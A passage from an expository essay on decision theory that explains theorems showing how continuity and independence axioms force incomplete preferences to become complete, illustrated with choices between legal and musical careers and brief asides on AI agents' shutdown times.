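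### The largest sets without gaps

Another way to describe an incomplete preference is to find sets of options in which every pair can be compared. Such a set is a maximal domain if adding any other option would introduce a pair that can't be compared. Gorno (2017), in *The structure of incomplete preferences*, used maximal domains to break incomplete preferences into complete parts. He showed that larger maximal domains correspond to more decisive preferences, and that under standard assumptions an observer can recover the domains from choices.

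For the agent that ranks by salary, the maximal domains are the two professions, which don't overlap, but maximal domains often do. The unanimity preference over lotteries with the prizes A, A+ and B is an example. A fair coin toss between A and B has expected utilities (1.5, 1). The agent prefers two other lotteries to the coin toss. One gives a 75% chance of A+ and a 25% chance of B, with expected utilities (1.5, 2.25). The other gives a one-third chance of A+ and a two-thirds chance of B, with expected utilities of about (2.33, 1). The agent has a gap between these two lotteries, so the coin toss belongs to at least two maximal domains. The sure musical career B has a gap with every other lottery, so it forms a maximal domain by itself.

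Gorno and Rivello ask when maximal domains are connected, and part of their answer involves jumps. A preference has a jump if x ≻ y and no option is both worse than x and better than y. They also need the set of options to be compact, which for a set of numbers means bounded and closed. So from here on, the two professions include their endpoints 0, 1, 2 and 3. The ranking by salary still satisfies both kinds of continuity.

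Suppose a preference satisfies both of Schmeidler's continuity conditions, the set of options is compact, and the options indifferent to any given option form a connected set. Then the preference has no jumps exactly when each of its maximal domains is either a whole component of the set of options or the set of all options indifferent to some option. If the set of options is connected, a preference with no jumps is therefore complete whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, as in Schmeidler's theorem. If there are several components, the pairs of options the agent cannot compare are those in different components, unless the agent has no strict preferences inside a component.

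The ranking by salary has no jumps, and its maximal domains are the two components. If the agent instead prefers all music to all law, the preference is complete, so its only maximal domain contains both professions. But there is a jump from the best-paid legal career, 1, to the worst-paid musical career, 2. If the agent values being a musician at an extra $10,000 instead, the jump disappears, but the agent is indifferent between 2.5 and 0.6, which form a disconnected set. Gorno and Rivello show that a complete, continuous preference on a compact set in several pieces must have at least one of these features: a jump or a disconnected set of indifferent options.

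Their main results assume only closed continuity, so they also cover incomplete preferences on a connected set. If a preference with closed continuity has a jump from y up to x, every maximal domain that contains both x and y is disconnected, because it splits into two disjoint closed sets: the options at least as good as x and the options at most as good as y. So a preference with closed continuity has no jumps if all its maximal domains are connected.

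For the converse, they assume that the set of options is compact and that the options indifferent to any given option form a connected set. Suppose a maximal domain split into two closed parts. Compactness would guarantee the best and worst options needed to find a member of one part that ranks above a member of the other, with no member of the domain between them. Since there are no jumps, some option outside the domain would lie between the two. That option would be comparable to everything in the domain, so the domain would not be maximal, which is a contradiction.

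Unanimity preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions when the prizes form a compact set and the utility functions are continuous. If an agent with such preferences can compare two lotteries, both belong to a connected set in which it can compare any two lotteries, but that set needn't include every lottery. The agent can move continuously from the coin toss between A and B to either of the two improvements, but it still can't compare the improvements with each other.

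This depends on the structure of lotteries, because a connected set of options can include one option that is better than another with none ranked between them. Gorno and Rivello give an example in which the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the agent weakly prefers x to y when two continuous functions, 1 − t² and t − t², are both at least as high at t = x as at t = y. Both functions equal 0 at 1, while at −1 they equal 0 and −2, so the agent prefers 1 to −1. But 1 − t² is higher at every number strictly between −1 and 1 than at either endpoint, so none of those numbers can be worse than 1, and none ranks between −1 and 1.

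### Lotteries join the pieces

The agent that ranks jobs by salary within each profession can leave jobs in different professions unranked against each other only if it never considers lotteries between the professions. Suppose its options now include, for every a from 0 to 1, a lottery that gives law at $60,000 with probability a and music at $50,000 otherwise. Suppose also that its preferences remain transitive and satisfy both kinds of continuity, with lotteries counting as nearby options when their probabilities are close.

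As in Step 1, transitivity and the two continuity conditions imply that the set of values of a for which this lottery is better than law at $40,000 or worse than law at $60,000 is both open and closed. The set contains a = 1, since law at $60,000 is better than law at $40,000. The interval from 0 to 1 is connected, so the set contains the whole interval, including a = 0, where the lottery is music at $50,000. Music at $50,000 is therefore better than law at $40,000 or worse than law at $60,000.

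The agent now has a comparison between the two professions, and the previous argument showed that one such comparison eliminates every gap between sure careers. The agent could consistently have those gaps when it chose only between sure careers, but not once it also has preferences over these lotteries. This argument does not use independence. It also does not depend on how different the outcomes are, so it applies equally to outcomes in which an AI agent shuts down at different times.

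Some sets of lotteries are disconnected. If every lottery is either entirely over legal careers or entirely over musical ones, the probability of a legal career is always 0 or 1, and no gradual change leads from one kind of lottery to the other. The set would still be disconnected if it also included lotteries with a less than 1% chance of a legal career and lotteries with a more than 99% chance. But an agent's designer usually can't choose which probabilities the agent will face, and expected utility theory normally includes every lottery over the prizes, even those that nobody will ever offer.

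## The theorem for lotteries: independence and two continuity axioms

The continuity axioms for lotteries restrict preferences only along straight lines between lotteries, but under Independence they are as strong as Schmeidler's two conditions. Dubra used this to adapt Schmeidler's theorem to lotteries.

**Theorem (2011).** Let ≿ be a nontrivial preorder on the lotteries over a finite set of prizes, and suppose it satisfies Independence. If ≿ satisfies any two of closed continuity for lotteries, open continuity for lotteries, and completeness, then it also satisfies the third.

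If an agent satisfies Independence and has at least one strict preference, it has all three properties, exactly one of them, or none, and any of the three can hold alone. The unanimity preference over the three careers satisfies only closed continuity. An agent satisfies only open continuity if it prefers one lottery to another only when both u₁ and u₂ are strictly higher, and otherwise never compares two different lotteries. An agent that always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of death, and looks at money only to break ties, is complete but violates both continuity axioms. It prefers ten dollars to five, but adding any chance of death to the ten dollars, however small, reverses that preference, which violates open continuity. It also prefers five dollars with any chance of death below 1% to ten dollars with a 1% chance, but not when both chances are exactly 1%, which violates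 closed continuity.

For complete preferences, the two continuity axioms are equivalent, for the same reason that Schmeidler's two conditions are. (Dubra states closed continuity only for mixtures at least as good as a given lottery, but Independence then implies the version for mixtures at most as good.) Dubra had to prove that the two continuity axioms together imply completeness.

### From straight lines to open and closed sets

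A set can contain every limit reachable along a straight line and still not be closed. A parabola with its lowest point removed is an example. A straight line meets this set in at most two points, so the set contains every limit along a line, but its points approach the missing one along the curve. If the lotteries at least as good as v could form such a set, closed continuity for lotteries would hold and Schmeidler's condition would fail.

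Independence excludes such shapes because it makes the set convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If p and p′ are both at least as good as v, then applying independence twice gives ap + (1−a)p′ ≿ av + (1−a)p′ ≿ v. With finitely many prizes, a convex set of more than one lottery has a member p that can be moved slightly in any direction in which the set extends without leaving the set. Now let q be the limit of a sequence of lotteries in the set, and let s be a member of the set near q. The set contains all mixtures of s with the lotteries around p. These mixtures surround the corresponding mixture of p and s and, if s is close enough to q, the corresponding mixture of p and q as well. So the set contains every lottery on the line from p to q, except perhaps q itself, and closed continuity for lotteries adds q.

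This step is a standard fact about convex sets. Galaabaatar and colleagues trace it to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's 1970 textbook on convex analysis, where he calls it "fundamental".

To prove open continuity, suppose p ≻ q and p gives every prize a positive probability. We need to show that every lottery close enough to p is also better than q. If there are m prizes, any small change to p is a combination of 2(m−1) basic shifts, each of which moves probability from the last prize to one of the others or back. By the strong Archimedean axiom, each shift has some positive size at which the shifted lottery is still better than q. We use the smallest of these sizes for every shift. By Independence, all mixtures of the shifted lotteries are also better than q, and they fill a region around p. With three prizes there are four shifts, and the region is a parallelogram centred at p. If p gives some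 prize probability zero, some shifts are impossible, so Dubra first mixes both p and q with a lottery that gives every prize the same chance.

The weak upper and lower sets are therefore closed, the strict ones are open, and Schmeidler's theorem does the rest.

### The cone of favourable directions

A more direct proof, which doesn't need Schmeidler's theorem, starts from the fact that under Independence an agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ.

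A direction is a list of changes in probability that add up to zero. For example, B − A moves probability from the legal career A to the musical career B. A direction v is favourable if there are lotteries p and q with p ≿ q such that p − q is a positive multiple of v. This definition is useful because, as McCarthy and Mikkola show, the same change can't be an improvement from one starting point and not from another.

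Suppose that p′ ≿ q′ and that p − q = λ(p′ − q′) for some positive number λ. Rearranging gives p + λq′ = q + λp′. Divide both sides by 1 + λ and write a for 1/(1+λ):

ap + (1−a)q′ = aq + (1−a)p′.

By Independence, p′ ≿ q′ implies ap + (1−a)p′ ≿ ap + (1−a)q′. The lottery on the right equals aq + (1−a)p′, so ap + (1−a)p′ ≿ aq + (1−a)p′. Independence then lets us cancel p′ from both sides, which leaves p ≿ q.

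Transitivity and Independence also imply that the sum of two favourable directions is favourable, as is any positive multiple of one. Mathematicians call a set with these properties a convex cone. In the triangle of careers it was the right-angled wedge. Every statement about the agent's preferences now has a counterpart about the cone:

| Preferences over lotteries | Directions |
|---|---|
| p ≿ q | p − q is favourable |
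| p ≻ q | p − q is strictly favourable: it is favourable and its opposite, q − p, is not |
| p ∼ q | p − q is neutral: it and its opposite are both favourable |
| gap between p and q | neither p − q nor its opposite is favourable |
| closed continuity | if v + εw is favourable for every small enough ε > 0, then v is favourable |
| open continuity | if v is strictly favourable, then for every direction w, v + εw is strictly favourable for every small enough ε > 0 |
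| completeness | every direction or its opposite is favourable |

Closed continuity makes the cone algebraically closed, and open continuity makes the set of strictly favourable directions algebraically open. "Algebraically" means that we check closedness and openness only along straight lines.

The row for open continuity needs an argument, because the strong Archimedean axiom only lets us move from p towards another lottery, and w might not point towards one. McCarthy and Mikkola solve this by mixing p and q with the same lottery. Suppose p ≻ q and w = r − s. Then ½p + ½s ≻ ½q + ½s. By the strong Archimedean axiom, this preference still holds if we replace a small enough share ε of the s on the left-hand side with r. The difference between the two sides is then ½[(p − q) + ε(r − s)], so (p − q) + εw is a strictly favourable direction.

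The cancelling step uses the converse half of Independence, that ap + (1−a)r ≿ aq + (1−a)r implies p ≿ q. Some authors assume only the other direction, that p ≿ q implies ap + (1−a)r ≿ aq + (1−a)r. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* gives an example with two prizes, in which the agent prefers getting the better prize for certain to every other lottery and is indifferent between all the others. This preference is complete and satisfies both one-way Independence and closed continuity as Dubra states it. But it violates open continuity, because adding any chance of the worse prize to the better one makes the agent indifferent between that lottery and the worse prize. Dubra's theorem would therefore be false if it assumed only one-way Independence. Authors who use the one-way version usually pair it with a stronger closed continuity axiom, which lets the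 weight vary in both of the lotteries compared. The same paper proves that this pair is equivalent to full Independence with ordinary closed continuity.

### The direct proof

Suppose the preference satisfies Independence and both continuity axioms. It is nontrivial, so some direction c is strictly favourable. We want to show that, for any other direction w, w or its opposite is favourable.

Move in a straight line from c to w, through the directions

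v(t) = (1−t)c + tw, for t from 0 to 1.

The direction v(0) = c is favourable. If v(t) is favourable at some later t, it is also favourable at every earlier one, because the earlier directions are sums of positive multiples of c and v(t). So the values of t for which v(t) is favourable form an interval starting at 0. Let T be the upper end of this interval. By closed continuity, v(T) is favourable.

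If T = 1, then w is favourable and we are done.

Suppose instead that T is less than 1. Then v(T) can't be strictly favourable, because by open continuity the directions just beyond it would be favourable too. So v(T) is neutral, and its opposite, −v(T), is also favourable. (This also means that T isn't 0, since c is strictly favourable.) The definition of v(T) gives

−Tw = −v(T) + (1−T)c.

Both terms on the right are favourable, so their sum is too. Dividing by T shows that −w is favourable. Either way, w doesn't correspond to a gap, so the preference is complete.

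To see how the proof works in terms of choices, suppose an agent prefers ten dollars to five and seems unable to compare a career in law with one in music. Suppose it faces two gambles. The first gives a musical career with probability t and ten dollars otherwise, and the second gives a legal career with probability t and five dollars otherwise. When t is tiny, open continuity implies that the agent prefers the first gamble, because a small enough chance of either career doesn't change its preference about the money. If the agent still finds the first gamble at least as good when t has risen to 1, it finds music at least as good as law. Otherwise there is a last value of t at which it still finds the first gamble at least as good, and there it must be indifferent between the two. At that value the first gamble still has the better money prize, so it must have the worse career, which means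 the agent prefers law.

The value of t at which the agent is indifferent also determines how strongly it prefers law to music. If t = 0.001, that preference is 999 times as strong as its preference for ten dollars over five, in the sense that 999 chances of the extra five dollars would exactly compensate for one chance of getting music instead of law. So a single strict preference, however trivial, gives the agent a unit for measuring every other difference. Every direction is some multiple of c plus a neutral direction, and the multiple is the difference in utility. The agent therefore maximizes the expected value of a single utility function.

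Israel Herstein and John Milnor derived such a utility function in 1953 from completeness, transitivity, Independence and closed continuity. By Dubra's theorem, open continuity can replace completeness in their list. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe completeness as a hidden assumption in that version, and point out that Herstein and Milnor's result is false if one drops completeness without replacing it.

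The unanimity preference over the three careers shows where the proof breaks down for an agent with gaps. Let c be A+ − A and w be B − A. The last favourable direction between them is at t = 1/3, on the edge of the wedge. This is the trade that moves twice as much probability to A+ as to B. The two axioms together would require the agent to be indifferent to this trade, but the agent strictly prefers to make it.

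Any agent that satisfies Independence and has both a gap and at least one strict preference must have such a point. The line from c to a direction that corresponds to a gap either has a last favourable direction that is strictly favourable, which violates open continuity, or has no last favourable direction, which violates closed continuity.

If an agent has no strict preferences, there is no direction c to start from, and the axioms allow its preferences to be incomplete. It could be indifferent between A and A+ and unable to compare either with B. Its favourable directions are then the multiples of A+ − A, positive and negative. These form a line, which is closed, and no direction is strictly favourable, so both continuity axioms hold.

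### Infinitely many prizes and uncertain states

Dubra's theorem covers only lotteries over finitely many prizes. McCarthy and Mikkola prove the same result for any convex set of options. If a nontrivial preorder on such a set satisfies Independence, then any two of closed continuity, open continuity (the strong Archimedean axiom) and completeness imply the third. The set can have any number of dimensions, meaning independent directions in which options can differ. The set of lotteries over m prizes has m − 1 dimensions.

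Theoretical models often have infinitely many prizes. For example, a salary could be any amount of money, and an event could happen at any time. The set of lotteries over such prizes has infinitely many dimensions.

The theorem for convex sets also covers choices where the probabilities of events aren't given. Economists often describe such choices with acts that assign a lottery to each possible state of the world. For example, an act might give a given chance of a prize if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. To mix two acts, we mix their lotteries state by state, so the acts form a convex set. McCarthy and Mikkola also mention Leonard Savage's framework, in which acts assign ordinary outcomes to states and there are no objective lotteries. One can define mixtures there too, under fairly modest further axioms.

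With uncertain states, gaps can come from beliefs as well as tastes. Suppose somebody would rather have a prize than not, but has no definite probability for rain tomorrow. She might have a gap between a ticket that wins the prize if it rains and one that wins it if a fair coin lands heads, and biasing the coin slightly might not help her decide. But if her preferences satisfy Independence and both continuity axioms, she can't have this gap either. There must be some bias of the coin at which she is indifferent between the two tickets.

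Dubra's own proof doesn't extend to infinitely many dimensions, at least not with the usual topologies. His argument for open sets takes the smallest of finitely many positive sizes. With infinitely many basic shifts, the sizes could approach zero, leaving no region around p. His argument for closed sets needs a convex set to contain a point with room around it, and in infinitely many dimensions there may be no such point.

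The second problem can occur. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* adapts an example that Victor Klee published in 1953. The example has uncountably many independent directions, one of which we call b. For every finite set of n other directions, we add them up, divide by n², and add b. The result is favourable, and so is everything we can get by adding and scaling such directions. If n is large, the part added to b is very small, since it has n terms, each with weight 1/n². With suitable choices of the other directions, the favourable directions come arbitrarily close to b. But b itself isn't favourable, because every favourable direction (other than no change at all) includes a positive amount of something besides b. No straight line of favourable directions leads to b either, so the preference satisfies closed continuity for lotteries even though its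 cone isn't closed.

Examples like this exist if and only if the number of dimensions is uncountable. It is uncountable for lotteries over all real-valued salaries, but countable if salaries come in whole cents and each lottery has finitely many possible prizes.

None of this affects the direct proof, which uses only the directions between c and w. These directions lie in a single plane, however many dimensions the set of options has.

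We can still use Schmeidler's theorem if we choose a different topology, in which a set of options is open if, from any member, we can move a little way towards any other option without leaving the set. Independence and the two continuity axioms for lotteries then give exactly Schmeidler's conditions, in any number of dimensions. The set of options is still connected, because we can turn any option into any other by gradually shifting the weights of a mixture.

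McCarthy and Mikkola call their own proof purely algebraic, since it assumes no topology on the options. Galaabaatar and colleagues object that the topology hasn't disappeared, because closed continuity for lotteries is a condition about closed sets of weights. They are right that the argument depends on the weights. It needs the favourable stretch to have an endpoint, which the real numbers between 0 and 1 guarantee and the fractions alone would not. But this is a very weak requirement, since it concerns only the probabilities and not the things that the agent is choosing between. (Galaabaatar and colleagues go on to prove a version without Independence.)

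The wider result matters because most work on incomplete preferences over risky or uncertain options uses these larger sets. According to McCarthy and Mikkola, almost every such model that assumes Independence also has a continuity axiom at least as strong as closed continuity or the weak Archimedean axiom, often with no discussion of the choice between the two kinds. Adding the strong Archimedean axiom to such a model with closed continuity would make the agent's preferences complete, unless the agent had no strict preferences.

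### Aumann's claim

The idea that the two continuity axioms limit incompleteness is older than Schmeidler's theorem. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) claimed without proof that under Independence, closed continuity and the strong Archimedean axiom make comparability an equivalence relation. That is, if x is comparable to y and y is comparable to z, then x is comparable to z. McCarthy and Mikkola found this remark, which later authors seem to have overlooked.

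If comparability is an equivalence relation, two careers must be comparable whenever both are better, or both are worse, than some third option. This is already a severe restriction, because someone who can't compare law and music can usually think of a job worse than both.

Aumann claimed only that comparability is an equivalence relation, but this implies completeness whenever the agent has a strict preference. Suppose x ≻ y, and let z be any option. By the strong Archimedean axiom, x mixed with a small enough chance of z is still better than y. The mixture and x are then both comparable to y, so by transitivity of comparability they are comparable to each other. They differ only in the small chance of z, so by Independence z is comparable to x. Since z could be any option, every option is comparable to x, and therefore to every other option.

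In a passage that Galaabaatar and colleagues quote, Aumann called the two axioms "equally plausible" and saw no reason to prefer one over the other. His own theory used a weaker assumption than either. Suppose every mixture of x and y that gives x some chance is better than z. Closed continuity then requires y to be at least as good as z. Aumann required only that z not be strictly better than y, so y and z could be incomparable.

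This assumption turned out to be too weak for one of his theorems. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that the theorem is true if one replaces the assumption with either of two stronger ones from the original paper, which seem to be the strong Archimedean axiom and closed continuity. Since either was enough, he didn't have to assume both, which would have ruled out the incomplete preferences his theory was meant to describe.

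## A weaker Archimedean axiom that allows separate classes of comparable options

Aumann assumed more than he needed. McCarthy and Mikkola show that, under Independence, closed continuity and the weak Archimedean axiom are enough to make comparability an equivalence relation. With only the weak axiom, completeness doesn't follow, so an agent can have both strict preferences and gaps. But these gaps occur only between separate classes of mutually comparable options, which makes them very unlike the gaps people usually have in mind.

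### Worse outcomes and incomparable outcomes

The two Archimedean axioms differ only in how they treat a small chance of an outcome that has a gap with the worse of the two options being compared. Suppose somebody prefers the better-paid legal career A+ to the worse-paid one, A. Both axioms require that A+ with some small enough chance of prison is still better than A, but only the strong axiom requires this when the small chance is of the musical career B instead of prison.

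It is hard to see why anyone would accept the weak axiom but reject the strong one. If a one-in-a-million chance of prison doesn't spoil the better-paid job, it would be odd if a one-in-a-million chance of a musical career did, since music, unlike prison, isn't worse than A. The weak axiom is more familiar, however. Under Independence, it is equivalent to the standard Archimedean axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if x ≻ y ≻ z, some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse.

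Under Independence, the weak axiom means that if directions v and w are both strictly favourable, then so is v − εw for some small positive ε. Making one improvement and undoing a small enough part of another is therefore still an improvement. The strong axiom requires the same for every direction w, favourable or not.

The weak axiom therefore rules out improvements that are infinitely more important than others. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* makes this precise by sorting strict preferences into Archimedean classes. Two strict preferences belong to the same class if neither is infinitely stronger than the other, and the weak axiom holds exactly when there is at most one class.

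The unanimity preference with the utility functions u₁ and u₂ fails this test. Of the trades in probability described earlier, one raised only u₁ and another raised only u₂. If the agent makes the first trade and reverses any part of the second, however small, u₂ falls and the result is not comparable to the original lottery. This agent's strict preferences fall into three classes: improvements on u₁ alone, on u₂ alone, and on both.

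Galaabaatar and colleagues use the name "Archimedean" for a different condition, which applies only when the third option is incomparable to one of the other two, the case the weak axiom leaves out. They prove that, combined with closed continuity, their condition is equivalent to the strong axiom, even when preferences are only semi-transitive.

### The theorem and an example on the plane

McCarthy and Mikkola prove the following for lotteries and for any other convex set of options.

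**Theorem.** Let ≿ be a preorder that satisfies Independence. If ≿ has any two of these properties, it also has the third:

- closed continuity;
- the weak Archimedean axiom;
- comparability is an equivalence relation.

Unlike the theorem about completeness, this one doesn't require a strict preference. An agent without any has all three properties.

The direct proof from the previous section still works for every direction we can build by adding and subtracting favourable ones. If x is comparable to y and y to z, then x − z is such a direction, because it is the sum of x − y and y − z, so x is comparable to z. Conversely, if comparability is an equivalence relation, it divides the options into classes in which any two options are comparable. The two continuity axioms are then equivalent within each class, as they are for complete preferences.

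Their example of an agent with all three properties and many gaps uses the points of a plane as options. The mixture of two points is their weighted average, and

x ≿ y if and only if x₁ ≥ y₁ and x₂ = y₂.

The agent wants more of the first coordinate and never compares points that differ in the second. This relation is clearly reflexive and transitive, and it satisfies the other axioms too:

- **Independence.** Mixing x and y with the same r multiplies both x₁ − y₁ and x₂ − y₂ by the weight a. This doesn't change the sign of the first difference or whether the second is zero.
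- **Closed continuity.** Consider the mixtures of p and q that are at least as good as r. Their second coordinate must equal r₂, which is true for every weight, for exactly one, or for none. Their first coordinate must be at least r₁, which is true on a closed interval of weights, possibly empty. The weights that meet both conditions form a closed set.
- **The weak Archimedean axiom.** If x ≻ y ≻ z, all three points have the same second coordinate, so only the first matters. For example, (2, 0) is better than (1, 0), which is much better than (−97, 0). Mixing (2, 0) with a chance ε of (−97, 0) gives a first coordinate of 2 − 99ε, which is still above 1 if ε is less than 1/99.

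Two points are comparable exactly when they have the same second coordinate, so comparability is an equivalence relation whose classes are the horizontal lines.

These preferences violate the strong axiom. The agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0), but mixing (1, 0) with a chance ε of (0, 1) gives (1 − ε, ε). However small ε is, the second coordinate isn't zero, so there is a preferential gap between the mixture and (0, 0). The strictly favourable directions all point horizontally to the right, and any tilt up or down gives a direction that isn't strictly favourable. The weak axiom allows these preferences because adding and subtracting horizontal directions never produces a tilted one.

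We get the same preference over lotteries if we let the first coordinate be the probability of A+ and the second the probability of B (music). The agent then compares two lotteries only if they give the same chance of music, and it prefers the one with the higher chance of the better-paid legal career. It prefers A+ to A, but it can't compare A with a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.999999 and music otherwise.

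This is also a unanimity preference. One utility function scores a lottery by its chance of A+, another by its chance of music, and a third by the negative of its chance of music. The last two are opposites, so they rank two lotteries the same way only when both lotteries have the same chance of music.

### How the classes are arranged

The lines in the plane illustrate a general result. Suppose the options form a vector space, so we can add any two of them and multiply any of them by any number. McCarthy and Mikkola show that, under Independence, closed continuity and the weak Archimedean axiom, each option splits uniquely into two components, and the agent can compare two options exactly when their second components are equal. Within each class of comparable options, any two options differ by a multiple of one favourable direction c plus a neutral direction, so the agent ranks them on a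 single scale.

We can therefore describe an option by its position on the scale, features that make no difference to the agent, and a label that must match another option's for the agent to compare the two. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* builds preferences from the same kinds of parts, combining an ordinary preference with one of complete indifference and one of complete incomparability. Within each class, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, with the same scale across classes.

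Lotteries don't form a vector space, but the result applies to the differences between them. Suppose there are three prizes, A, A+ and B, and an agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between A and B. There are only two independent directions, A+ − A and B − A, and only the first is favourable. So any two comparable lotteries must differ by a multiple of A+ − A, and the classes are line segments parallel to the side of the triangle that joins A and A+. The preference in the example is therefore the only one that satisfies the axioms with this strict preference and this gap.

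Aumann had claimed the same decomposition for finite-dimensional vector spaces, but he assumed the strong axiom. Under that axiom, an agent with any strict preference can compare every pair of options, so there are no gaps for the decomposition to describe.

The single scale forces the agent to compare a raise in law with a raise in music. Suppose the agent prefers a better-paid musical career, B+, to B, but has a gap between every legal career and every musical one. A coin toss between A+ and B is better than one between A and B, and so is a coin toss between A and B+. The agent must therefore be able to compare the two better tosses with each other. Varying the chances then gives an exact exchange rate between the two raises. Somebody who finds the two professions impossible to compare would probably find the raises just as hard to compare.

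There is also a practical problem. In the triangle, two lotteries picked at random almost certainly give different chances of music, so there is almost certainly a gap between them. Real options are like this too. If taking a legal job at $100,000 makes it one in a billion less likely that you end up as a musician than taking one at $50,000, the agent in the example has a gap between the two jobs. (Classes defined by the time at which an AI agent shuts down would raise the same problem.)

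### No common superior and no common inferior

Like Aumann's claim, the theorem implies that if there is a gap between two options, no third option is better than both or worse than both.

Ordinary hard choices are almost never like this. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) describes someone choosing between law and medicine who cares about a sense of accomplishment, good relationships with her children and financial security. She may be unable to rank the two careers, but both are better than a dull, badly paid job that keeps her away from her children, and worse than a career that combined everything she likes about each. As McCarthy and Mikkola point out, people who find two alternatives hard to compare can easily imagine something better than both and something worse than both.

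A third career may not be necessary. If she can compare any two careers within each profession, and can compare just one career in the first profession with one in the second, then she can again compare every career in one with every career in the other.

The law and music example shows which choices cause the trouble. Suppose a job C is worse than both the legal career A and the musical career B, and we offer the agent either A for certain or a gamble that gives B with probability s and C otherwise. At s = 0 the gamble is just C, so the agent prefers A. At s = 1 the gamble is B, and there is a gap between A and B. By closed continuity, there is a largest value of s at which A is at least as good as the gamble. If A were strictly better there, then by the weak axiom it would still be better after we replaced a small enough chance of C with B, so this value of s wouldn't be the largest. The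 agent is therefore indifferent between A and the gamble. But B is better than the gamble, which still includes some chance of C, so B is better than A and there is no gap.

Someone who really can't compare law and music would probably find no such break-even point. As the chance of music rose, she would stop preferring the legal career without ever becoming indifferent.

Chang's argument for parity also starts from a common inferior. Her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She thinks a small difference in a single respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So if Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, he is also comparable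 to Michelangelo.

Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par. The theorem also implies that two options are comparable if both are better than a third, but in a stricter sense, in which one of the two must be better or they must be equally good. An agent who ranks Mozart and Michelangelo on a par, and both above the bad sculptor, must therefore violate at least one of the axioms.

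The gaps that remain look more like what philosophers call noncomparability. In the encyclopedia's example, the number four and the colour blue can't be compared in tastiness because neither has a taste. Philosophers, it says, consider such cases of no interest for practical reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because the agent in the plane can compare each option with others in its class. But no shared consideration connects one class to another, whereas the same considerations apply to law and medicine, which are still hard to compare.

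Preferences with more realistic gaps can still satisfy closed continuity. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* gives an example in which any two options have a common superior. In a version with careers, the agent prefers one lottery to another if its expected salary is higher by at least $40,000 times the difference between their chances of a music career. The agent can't rank law at $60,000 against music at $50,000, but prefers law at $90,000 to both.

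This agent violates the weak axiom. It prefers law at $90,000 to music at $50,000, which it prefers to music at $10,000. A mixture of law at $90,000 with a 1% chance of music at $10,000 has an expected salary of $89,200, which is $39,200 more than music at $50,000. The mixture and music at $50,000 differ by 99 percentage points in their chance of music, so the agent needs an advantage of $39,600 to prefer the mixture. There is therefore a gap between these two options, and the same happens at every smaller chance of music at $10,000.

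Music at $10,000 is not catastrophic, so this is not the kind of case that makes the weak axiom attractive. The preference is lost so easily because a $40,000 salary advantage is only just enough to produce it. If the legal career paid $91,000, the agent would accept a 1% chance of music at $10,000. An agent with gaps can therefore violate the axiom without treating any outcome as infinitely bad.

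### One option comparable to everything

If one option is comparable to every other, then any two options are comparable through it, so the preference is complete. The agent then also satisfies the strong Archimedean axiom.

If one prize is comparable to each of the others, then any two lotteries are comparable, because the difference between the lotteries is a combination of differences between that prize and the others. With ten prizes, nine comparisons are enough. They needn't all involve the same prize, as long as they connect all ten, directly or through other prizes.

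In the earlier case, where careers and unemployment were certain outcomes, an agent could prefer every career to unemployment and still have a gap between every legal career and every musical one. Independence, closed continuity and the weak Archimedean axiom together rule this out once the agent's options include lotteries over these outcomes. Likewise, an agent that satisfies these axioms and regards death as worse than any career can't have a gap between any two careers.

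## Whether giving up independence or transitivity makes room for gaps

An agent could try to keep both kinds of continuity in full and make room for gaps by giving up Independence or transitivity. Independence seems the better candidate, because many people violate it. Someone might prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same prize ($1 million in the first choice, nothing in the second). They differ only in the remaining 11%, where both choices compare an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Independence therefore requires her to choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. The economist Maurice Allais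 used choices like these to argue against the axiom in 1953.

Giving up Independence alone doesn't make room for gaps if an agent satisfies Schmeidler's two continuity conditions, because his theorem doesn't assume Independence. The remaining question is whether an agent that violates Independence can have gaps and still satisfy Dubra's conditions, which apply only along straight lines.

### Betweenness and cone-monotonicity

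Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, showed that either of two weaker axioms can replace Independence in Dubra's theorem.

Betweenness requires a mixture of two lotteries p and q to lie between them in preference. If p ≻ q, every mixture that gives both a positive weight is worse than p and better than q. If p ∼ q, every mixture is indifferent to both. For an agent without gaps, Independence makes the indifference curves in the triangle of lotteries parallel straight lines. Betweenness keeps them straight but lets them fan out, which is enough to allow Allais's choices.

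Cone-monotonicity is based on the idea that certain changes in probability are always improvements. When the prizes are amounts of money, moving probability from smaller amounts to larger ones is such a change. The new lottery first-order stochastically dominates the original, which means it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given amount, and a higher chance for some amounts. Karni and Safra point out that an agent who always prefers dominant lotteries satisfies cone-monotonicity. This is a very weak demand, since few people would turn down a better chance of more money.

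Betweenness is a less secure assumption, because Camerer and Ho report in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* that experimental subjects often violate it, and they rule out intransitive preferences as the explanation. If the theorem needed betweenness to derive completeness, it would not apply to many people.

### Completeness without any such axiom

Galaabaatar and colleagues show that completeness doesn't depend on either axiom.

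**Theorem (2018).** Let ≿ be a reflexive and nontrivial relation on a set in which any two options have mixtures. Suppose that

- ≿ is semi-transitive, and indifference is transitive;
- ≿ satisfies closed continuity for mixtures, both for those at least as good as a given option and for those at most as good;
- ≿ satisfies the Archimedean condition below.

Then ≿ is complete and transitive.

When x ≻ y, the Archimedean condition requires that if z has a gap with y, some mixture of x and z is still better than y. It also requires that if w has a gap with x, x is still better than some mixture of y and w. Each mixture must give both of its options positive weight.

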